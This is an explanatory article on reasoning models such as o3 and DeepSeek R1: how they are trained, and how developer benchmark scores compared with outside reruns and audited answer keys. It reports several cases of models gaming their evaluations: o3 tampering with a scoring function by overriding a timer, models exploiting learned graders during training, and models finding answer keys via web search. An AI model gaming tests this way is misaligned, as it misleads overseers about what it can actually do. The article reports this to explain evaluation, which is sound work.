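# Reasoning models such as o3: how multi-step reasoning and reliability on difficult instructions are measured

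## What a reasoning model is and how it differs from a general language model

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. This text, known as the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words for a single mathematics problem and often contains false starts, checks and changes of method. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and announced a stronger successor, o3, that December. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, publishing the model and much of its method. Most leading models now work this way. Their developers report large gains on difficult questions in mathematics, science and programming, and researchers now study whether those gains hold when the test is repeated, reworded or lengthened.

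### From predicting text to writing out a working

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different runs.

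The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 is built on, has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers usually add two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are general models of this type.

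General language models can already produce intermediate reasoning steps when prompted to. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few examples with written-out steps before each question. With eight such examples and no retraining, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. This probably works because a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, so writing out intermediate results gives it more computation and lets it use those results in later steps.

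Prompting can improve a model's reasoning only so far, because the model copies the style of explanation that people write down. DeepSeek's researchers note in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that human-written solutions tend to leave out the doubt and checking that led to them. They instead let the model try many solutions of its own and reinforced the ones that led to correct answers.

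### The training loop

DeepSeek built R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, almost entirely with this loop. According to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model receives 32 questions at each training step and writes 16 separate attempts at each, 512 in total. A short template requires the working first and the answer after it, each between its own pair of markers. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs submitted code against prepared test cases. As Science News explains in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if correct and zero otherwise, plus a secondary reward for placing the working between the right markers. Researchers call this kind of signal a verifiable reward because it comes from an automatic check rather than human opinion.

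A raw reward is not yet a good training signal. A correct answer to an easy question carries little information, while a correct answer to a question that usually defeats the model carries a lot. DeepSeek's solution, which its researchers first set out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, is to compare each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

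advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two end in the right answer, the group's mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the six wrong ones. If seven of the eight had succeeded, the advantage would have been only +0.38 for each success and −2.65 for the single failure. A format reward that all eight attempts receive does not change these advantages. To keep each update small, training caps how much a step can gain by changing a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting too far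 from a reference copy.

Before this, the usual method required a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate partway through an attempt how well the attempt would turn out. This is hard to estimate when the reasoning is long, because a later step may overturn an earlier one. The group average replaces this estimate, so the second network is not needed.

The formula has two consequences that matter when testing such a model later. First, if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant of the method that admits only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt, so the model learns from questions it sometimes gets right. Second, a single advantage covers the whole attempt. If a trace contains a blunder but still reaches the correct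 number, training reinforces the blunder along with the rest. If a careful trace has a slip in its last line that makes the answer wrong, training treats every step as a failure.

DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to grade answers or individual steps in reasoning tasks, because it had observed that a model in large-scale training finds ways to score well with such a grader without solving the problem. The supplement documents a case from related work on helpfulness, where the score from a learned grader kept rising while results on programming problems fell. As a result of this choice, the training loop works best where a program can check whether an answer is right, which is possible for much of mathematics and programming but rather little of essay writing.

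### What the training did to DeepSeek's models

Reports on reasoning models use a few basic testing terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring them. Most mathematics benchmarks use final-answer grading, which compares the final answer with a key and ignores the working. The most common score is pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt. Because one attempt involves luck, testers usually make several and average the results. For AIME 2024, DeepSeek generated 64 answers to each question and averaged their scores. A change from 40% to 50% is a gain of ten percentage points but also a 25% increase, so reports that leave out the word "points" can mislead readers.

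AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The 2024 edition has thirty problems across two exams, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 edition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. The average human participant scored 37.8%.

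The workings also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the model's own adaptation, with no outside intervention. But according to the preprint, DeepSeek cut attempts off at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 of 10,400, then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and length jumped. So some of the late gain came from the experimenters' decision to allow longer workings. The same caution applies to the much-quoted "aha moment", in which the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait" and starts again. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, close to when DeepSeek raised the limit. A wider list of reflective words ("mistake", "verify", "check" and others) became five to seven times as frequent over the whole run. Longer traces have more room for such words, and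 counting them does not show that the checks caught any errors.

R1-Zero was awkward to use because its traces were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the same base model and trained it on several thousand examples of readable, conversational working. It then ran the reinforcement learning loop with an added reward for sticking to one language. Next, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 more examples, including ordinary writing tasks, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. That last round included a reward for human preferences, but only for the final 400 steps, because using it for longer encouraged the gaming described above.

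The supplement compares these models with DeepSeek-V3, a general model built on the same base. Since size and pretraining are identical, this is one of the cleanest comparisons of training methods that a developer has published.

| Benchmark and what it contains | V3 (general) | R1-Zero (loop only) | R1 (loop and other stages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: competition mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
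| LiveCodeBench: programming contest problems | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| IFEval: writing tasks with checkable requirements | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The gains are largest on tasks where reinforcement learning had a reliable checker and plenty of problems. They are modest on software repair, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning because each check takes so long. On IFEval, where a prompt might ask for a text under a certain length or without commas, R1-Zero scored below even the untuned base model's 58.6%. The later training stages restored most of that ability, but R1 still finished 2.8 points behind the general model. Improving at mathematics did not make the model better at following instructions, so DeepSeek had to train for that separately.

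There is some evidence that R1's gain in mathematics did not come only from memorizing published solutions. The model solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems, which appeared after its release, slightly below its score on the previous year's problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a continuing debate over whether the training loop creates new ability or helps the model draw more dependably on what it learned in pretraining.

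### What OpenAI has disclosed about o3

Far less is public about o3. In the system card, the safety and testing document released with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) states that it trained both models "with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". It adds that the models learn through training to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. OpenAI describes the sources of the training data only in broad terms: public internet text, material from partner companies, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated.

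In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) reports that it increased both the computation used to train the models and the amount of reasoning they do when answering by a further factor of ten, and that results were still improving. It also used reinforcement learning to teach the models when to use tools, such as a web search or a Python program, while reasoning.

Neither document gives the number of parameters, the learning algorithm, the form of the reward, or the mix of problems. It is reasonable to guess, but not confirmed, that OpenAI trained o3 in a loop resembling DeepSeek's. OpenAI also shows users only a summary of the reasoning trace, so outside researchers have to study how o3 reasons mainly from its answers. By contrast, anyone with enough hardware can run R1 and read every token of its reasoning.

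### Ways of spending computation on an answer

After training, a developer or user can still improve a model's answers by using more computation on each question. This is usually called test-time compute, and it takes several forms that are not always distinguished in published scores.

The most direct difference is that a reasoning model produces longer working. DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, using under 7,000 on the easy problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason in this way, solved 24.7% with answers averaging 711 tokens. R1 adjusts the length of its reasoning automatically and sometimes uses more than a simple question needs. OpenAI gives users partial control through a "reasoning effort" setting, with levels such as low, medium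 and high. It ran the launch evaluations of o3 and o4-mini at the high setting, so the published charts show a somewhat different product from the one people use at lower settings.

Majority voting uses the computation to sample many step-by-step solutions to the same question, then keeps only the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the procedure. The resulting scores are labeled consensus@k or cons@k, where k is the number of attempts. With 40 attempts per question, PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

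Voting, which takes the most common answer across many attempts, can succeed even when the model is usually wrong, as long as no single wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a model gets the right answer 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten other values, at 7% each. In forty attempts, the right answer will get about twelve votes and each wrong answer about three. But if the model makes the same mistake in 40% of attempts, that mistake will tend to win the vote, and more attempts make this outcome more likely.

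Voting across many attempts does little for a weak model on hard problems. Over 64 attempts, it raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 from 9.3% to 13.4%, and R1's from 79.8% to 86.7%. Token use does not account for the gap between the two models, because DeepSeek found that on the 2024 competition problems, sixteen GPT-4o answers per question used more tokens in total than one R1 answer and still brought hardly any improvement. DeepSeek attributes this to the fact that separate attempts cannot build on one another, while a model working through one long solution can return to an earlier step and correct it.

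A related method also makes many attempts but picks one by some test other than popularity. A program might be tested on sample inputs, while a second model can score candidate solutions to a mathematical problem. Selection can do no better than pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. R1's pass@64 on AIME 2024 is 90.0%, or 27 of the 30 problems. Majority vote solved 26, so a perfect selector would have solved one more.

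Some reasoning models can also call tools while working through a problem. A model that can run Python may write a short program to do error-prone arithmetic or check every case, instead of working through them in text. With Python available, o3 scored 98.4% pass@1 and 100% consensus@8 on AIME 2025, and OpenAI warns against comparing such results with those of models that had no tools. R1 could not use tools when it was released. Two scores on the same benchmark may thus differ because of the model, the effort setting, the number of attempts or the tools, and the percentage alone does not show which.

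### From o1 to the thinking switch

OpenAI's o-series of models was short-lived. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, and its system card says the model was trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before responding (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI announced o3 the same month, released the smaller o3-mini in January 2025, and released o3 and o4-mini on April 16. In June it added o3-pro, a version of o3 "designed to think longer" to give more reliable responses. That description could equally mean that the model produces a longer chain of thought or that it makes several attempts in parallel.

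OpenAI had already written in the April announcement that it was merging the reasoning abilities of the o-series with the conversational style of its GPT models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined the two using a router that sends easy questions to a quick model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. Its successor, GPT-5.1, came in Instant, Thinking and Pro versions, and OpenAI removed them from ChatGPT in March 2026 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Other companies arrived at similar designs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, let users set how many tokens the model could use for thinking, and many models since then have had a thinking mode that users can switch on or off.

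By late 2026, the difference between a reasoning model and a general one has largely become a matter of settings. In its schedule of model retirements, OpenAI recommends replacing o3 with gpt-6.1-sol, a general-purpose model, and o3-pro with the same model with its reasoning mode set to "pro". The training data also overlap. DeepSeek trained R1 on ordinary writing tasks as well as mathematics, and found that the web pages used to pretrain R1's base model already contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A "general" model today has probably been trained on a good deal of machine-written reasoning before any reinforcement learning starts. The two types still differ in whether developers have trained the model to produce long reasoning of its own, and whether that reasoning is switched on for a given question.

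OpenAI removed o4-mini from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and o3 on August 26, the date set in its *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026). Developers can still use o3 through the API, which lets other software call OpenAI's models, until o3's scheduled shutdown on December 11, 2026. After that, researchers without a special arrangement will be unable to repeat or vary o3 experiments and will have to rely on answers that earlier testers saved. Researchers can keep experimenting with R1 because its parameters are free to download.

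## Scores reported by developers and what outside testers found: the case of o3

OpenAI published two sets of results under the name o3, each from a different model. It presented the first in December 2024, when only selected testers could use the model, and the second in April 2025, when o3 went on sale. Much of the dispute over o3's scores comes from comparing December results with April ones.

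### What OpenAI reported

According to notes the software developer Simon Willison took during OpenAI's December livestream, o3 scored 96.7% on AIME 2024, against 83.3% for o1 and 56.7% for o1-preview. Those scores correspond to 29, 25 and 17 correct answers out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, o3 scored 87.7% and o1 scored 78.0%. OpenAI also announced results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI. Outside organizations had designed both tests and later reran them on the released model.

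At the April launch, OpenAI claimed new best results for o3 on SWE-bench, Codeforces programming contests and MMMU, a set of college-level questions that include images. It also tested o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many academic fields. However, OpenAI named the smaller, cheaper o4-mini as the best model it had tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

The result closest to everyday use is also the hardest to assess. According to OpenAI, external experts found that o3 made 20 percent fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, with particular strength in programming, business consulting and creative ideation. In its announcement, OpenAI does not state how many experts or tasks there were, how it chose them, what counted as a major error, or whether the experts knew which model had written which answer. It also omits the error rates, so readers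 cannot tell whether major errors fell, for example, from 50 per hundred tasks to 40 or from 5 to 4. That difference affects how closely users need to check the model's work.

OpenAI reports that external evaluators rated o3 and o4-mini above their predecessors on instruction following. It credits "improved intelligence and the inclusion of web sources", so the evaluators were apparently judging the models together with their search tool. In a narrower test described in the system card, OpenAI gave the models conflicting instructions in system, developer and user messages and counted how often they obeyed the highest-priority message. o3 did about as well as o1, and o4-mini did slightly worse.

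### How the test conditions affect the scores

OpenAI obtained the April scores with high reasoning effort and under several other conditions, which it lists in footnotes. Some of these conditions have little effect on the scores, but others change what the test measures.

Access to Python makes a large difference to scores. Because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a short program can sometimes find one by trying all the cases. With Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, slightly above o3's 98.4%. The problems were meant for people working without a computer, so these scores measure how well the models use one to solve them.

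SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repairs to real software. OpenAI left out 23 that would not run on its systems and scored the models on the other 477. A model that solved 70% of those, or about 334, would score 66.8% on the full set if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all. That is a range of almost five points, though the true effect is probably much smaller. OpenAI also let the models work with up to 256,000 tokens of text at once, which raised o4-mini's solve rate by about 3% and o3's by less than 1%.

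A model that can search the web may find the answer key. OpenAI blocked websites from which it had seen models cheat. It also had a second reasoning model read every token of each attempt, and OpenAI marked an attempt as wrong if the tested model had opened a page whose main purpose was to give the answer to that exact question. OpenAI allowed manuals and research papers that happened to contain the answer. Most of the rejected attempts involved problems whose exact solutions appeared on several websites unrelated to Humanity's Last Exam. Someone who defined cheating differently would get a different score from the same attempts. OpenAI adds that outsiders may be unable to reproduce its browsing results exactly, because ChatGPT and the API use different search engines.

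In tau-bench, a test of customer-service work, a language model also plays the customer. OpenAI averaged five runs and, for some results, replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the customer because GPT-4.1 follows instructions much better. An assistant can fail a task because the simulated customer made a mistake, so changing the customer model can raise the score even if the assistant stays the same.

Scores also depend on whether testers check how the model achieved them. METR, a research nonprofit, tested early versions of o3 before release and found attempts to game the scoring in roughly 1% of runs, though the rate varied widely between tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a faster version of a GPU operation. It successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs, for example by overriding the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. METR gave such runs a score of zero,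 but a scorer that read only the timer would have ranked them among the best.

### More correct answers and more false ones

OpenAI's results on factual questions show that accuracy alone can hide a loss of reliability. PersonQA contains questions about people that can be answered from publicly available facts, and SimpleQA contains about four thousand short factual questions. For both, OpenAI reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes false claims.

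| Test and measure | o3 | o1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

On PersonQA, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 and about twice as many false ones. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall and calls for more research into the cause.

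If both rates are shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92 of every 100 PersonQA questions and o1 answered 63. (The SimpleQA rates add up to between 0.91 and 1.00, which fits this assumption.) Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more false ones. o1 was right on about 75% of the questions it answered, and o3 on about 64%. o3 has the higher accuracy across all the questions, but someone who needs to trust the answers they get would have reason to prefer o1.

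### FrontierMath: over 25% announced, about 10% measured

FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. The model submits its answer as a short Python function, and a program checks it.

In December 2024, Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, said that existing models scored below 2% on the test and that o3, "in aggressive test-time compute settings", scored over 25%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the exact score as 25.2%. On April 18, 2025, two days after o3 went on sale, Epoch reported that the released model scored around 10% in its own testing.

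Epoch, quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, gave three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and manages its tools and attempts. It might also have used more computation on each answer. Finally, OpenAI used a November 2024 version of the problem set with 180 problems, while Epoch used a February 2025 version with 290.

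The gap is too wide to be due to chance. The random error is about three points for a score of 25% on 180 problems, and under two points for a score of 10% on 290. The change of problems cannot easily explain the gap either. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 solved, and 10% of 290 means 29. If the larger set contained all of the smaller one, the released model solved at most 16% of the original 180, even if all 29 of its successes were among them.

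The amount of computation used is a more likely explanation for the gap. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch later measured. If that score came from an ordinary amount of computation, most of the gap already existed in OpenAI's own results before it changed the model, and the headline figure described what o3 could do with computing resources that no customer would be able to buy.

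Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch's tests and that o3-mini also finished ahead of o3. These results complicate any explanation based on model strength, because OpenAI's largest reasoning model came third among the company's own models on the test OpenAI had used to introduce it.

### Who paid for FrontierMath and who can see it

The dispute drew extra attention because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The funding became public on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 then still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch may test any model on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needs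 OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch also acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these terms. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

OpenAI's access to the answers is not evidence that it trained on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" on the problems with withheld solutions. The released model solves one problem in ten, which suggests that it had not memorized the answers. The preview could have memorized them, and nobody outside OpenAI can test it now.

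### ARC-AGI: the preview and the released model

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no specialist knowledge, and most people find them manageable. ARC Prize keeps a "semi-private" set of 100 tasks off the internet to test commercial models on puzzles they are unlikely to have seen.

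ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the o3 preview scored 75.7% on an ARC-AGI test set with 6 attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The larger o3 run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one. By a later price estimate, it cost roughly $4,560 per task, compared with $26 for the smaller run and about $5 to pay a person to do the task.

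In the large run, the preview made many more attempts at each puzzle, but the attempts were no longer than in the small run. The small run used 33.5 million tokens for 100 tasks and the large one used 5.7 billion, which works out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. The extra attempts raised the score by twelve points.

The released model did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) covers 740 tasks at three levels of reasoning effort.

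| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts per task | 75.7% | not tested |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per task | 87.5% | not tested |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| Released o3, high effort | no valid score | no valid score |

At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, still well below the preview's lower figure.

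In the high-effort run, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before the rest timed out or failed. It got 82% of those 37 right, which is close to the preview's best result but overstates the released model's performance, because the tasks it answered were in effect the easier ones. The answers that arrived first were more often correct, and the tasks with no answer tended to be ones that models at lower settings also failed.

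Counting every missing answer as wrong would also be unfair. o3 solved about 30 tasks in the high-effort run, so it would score about 30%, below the 41% it reached at low effort. That score would mostly measure how often the service timed out. The true figure could be anywhere between 30% and 93%, so ARC Prize kept the run off its leaderboard. It also found that high effort used more tokens than medium effort to reach the same answers on tasks that both had solved.

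### Why the released model scored lower

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model could now process images, used less computation, and had been trained further for chat and other product uses. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimized it for cost, speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ from December's.

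OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. These are separate from the semi-private tasks, so the preview had not seen the answers to those, but it had seen many puzzles in the same format. OpenAI did not train the released model directly on ARC-AGI, although ARC Prize thinks the model was probably exposed to it indirectly because the public tasks are widely available online. ARC Prize wrote in December that it had not yet tested a version without this training, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

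Training on ARC tasks cannot explain the fall on FrontierMath, where the score also dropped by more than half. The change of model and the reduction in computation are the most likely main causes, because the two tests have little else in common. On ARC-AGI-1, repeated attempts cannot fully explain the drop, because the preview with only 6 attempts still beat the released model at medium effort by 23 points. Training on the public ARC tasks may well account for part of that gap. Separating the causes would require running the preview with and without the ARC training, at the released model's settings, but OpenAI never made the preview available for such a test.

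The drop from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 is easier to interpret because the model and settings stayed the same and only the tasks changed. At medium effort, o3's score fell from 53% to 2.9%. This shows that a good score on one set of puzzles was a poor guide to performance on a harder set in the same format. It does not show that o3 had memorized the first version, because ARC Prize designed the second to be harder for AI, with several rules to combine and symbols to interpret.

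### Where the two tests stand now

Later models have beaten all of these scores. FrontierMath now has 338 problems, after a revision in June 2026 that corrected many faulty ones. Its hardest group, Tier 4, was added after the set on which o3 scored 10% and is more difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on Tier 4 for the model the company released in September 2026. Two of the tier's 43 problems are public, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41.

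OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, but this cannot be the main reason models now do well on it. In the same table, OpenAI lists a score of 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from its competitor Anthropic, which has no such access.

With so few problems, each is worth 2.4 points, so small changes in a test run visibly shift the score. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared snapshots of the launch page. Within three hours on September 3, Fable 5.1's score on one test fell from 87.8% to 78%, and by the next day it had risen to 83%. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back. The starting scores match those for Tier 4, where Fable 5.1's drop would amount to four problems and GPT-5.6 Sol's to one.

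Progress on the ARC-AGI tests has been just as fast. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Nineteen months earlier, no version of o3 had reached 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's and Google's best models are within a few points of GPT-6.2. Small systems have caught up too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of this year's competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from last year's winning score of 24.03%, with an open-source program that runs without an internet connection.

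ARC Prize launched a third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score takes into account how many actions a player needs compared with people who tried the same games. The earlier disagreement about test conditions has returned, this time over the harness, the software that connects the model to the test.

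In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this had held back GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score tripled when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize now also tests models with a "provider adapter", which allows both.

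| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under standard conditions, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The harness also changes how much reasoning effort matters. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no reasoning effort.

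ARC Prize defends both measurements. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI has a stronger case here than it had with o3 in one respect, because the settings behind the higher Astra scores are available to anyone who uses its API. The higher o3 scores depended on a model and an amount of computation that customers never got.

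Developers still choose which result to put forward. Fortune reports that a draft of the Astra announcement gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI told the magazine that such adjustments to drafts are normal. In ARC Prize's runs with the adapter, the model scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI states that it publishes the highest score at any effort. The difference is trivial here, but on a test with more random variation, reporting the best of six settings would regularly overstate the model's performance.

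### What a rerun can settle

Outside reruns can establish how the publicly available product performs under stated conditions. Epoch and ARC Prize did this for o3 within a week of its launch. Their reruns disproved the natural assumption that buyers would get the model OpenAI had announced in December. They did not show that OpenAI's December scores were false. ARC Prize had itself run the preview on ARC-AGI, and the FrontierMath score remains plausible for the amount of computation OpenAI says it used.

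Outside testers cannot repeat some of OpenAI's evaluations. They don't have the tasks or grading rules for the expert study behind the "20 percent fewer major errors" figure, so OpenAI is the only source for it. When outside testers do repeat a benchmark, they usually use the same questions and answer key. If the key is wrong, or if the questions were in the training data, the developer and the outside testers can get the same misleading score.

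## Audits of the tests: wrong answer keys, leaked problems and newly written ones

Suppose a mathematics test has 300 questions and the answer key is wrong on 100 of them. A solver who gets every question right will match the key on the other 200 and score 67%. Outside testers can rerun the test as often as they like and will get 67% every time. More generally, if a share e of the keys is wrong,

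measured score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

where a is the model's accuracy on questions with a correct key, and m is how often it gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key. For a model that works the problems out, m is usually close to zero. With a third of the keys wrong, accuracies of 90% and 60% turn into scores of 60% and 40%. The better model still ranks first, but the gap between the two narrows.

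Memorization raises m. A model that had memorized the whole key would score 100%, well above the perfect solver's 67%. A model that had memorized the key to half the questions and could solve 60% of the rest would also beat the perfect solver, with 70%. It would get 50 points from memory and about 20 from reasoning, since only about two-thirds of its correct answers would match the key. A score above the ceiling is therefore a warning sign but not proof of a leak, because a model can also make the same mistake as the question's author or guess what a garbled question was meant to ask.

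### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

It is plausible for a third of the problems in a difficult test to be faulty. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* repeated that estimate in October 2025. The analysis counted the problems that models had solved in any run, allowed generously for further attempts, and concluded that the models of the time could solve at most 70%. The natural interpretation was that the rest were too hard for them.

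In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grading program. Epoch regraded the saved answers, and five versions and settings of OpenAI's models gained credit. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch corrected it and retested every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, but only two solved it. Epoch also found a misstated problem among the public samples. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed but received no credit.

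Epoch then used AI to help review the whole collection. On May 11, it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had checked the flags thoroughly. It released the corrected version on June 12. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems.

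| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems after the audit | 295 | 43 |

The final share of faulty problems was six times the original estimate and higher than the share flagged in May. Human reviewers evidently did not dismiss the AI's flags as false alarms, though the "fatal" errors counted in May and the "errors" counted in June may not be quite the same category. Epoch repaired nearly all the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 but dropped more than a third of those in Tier 4.

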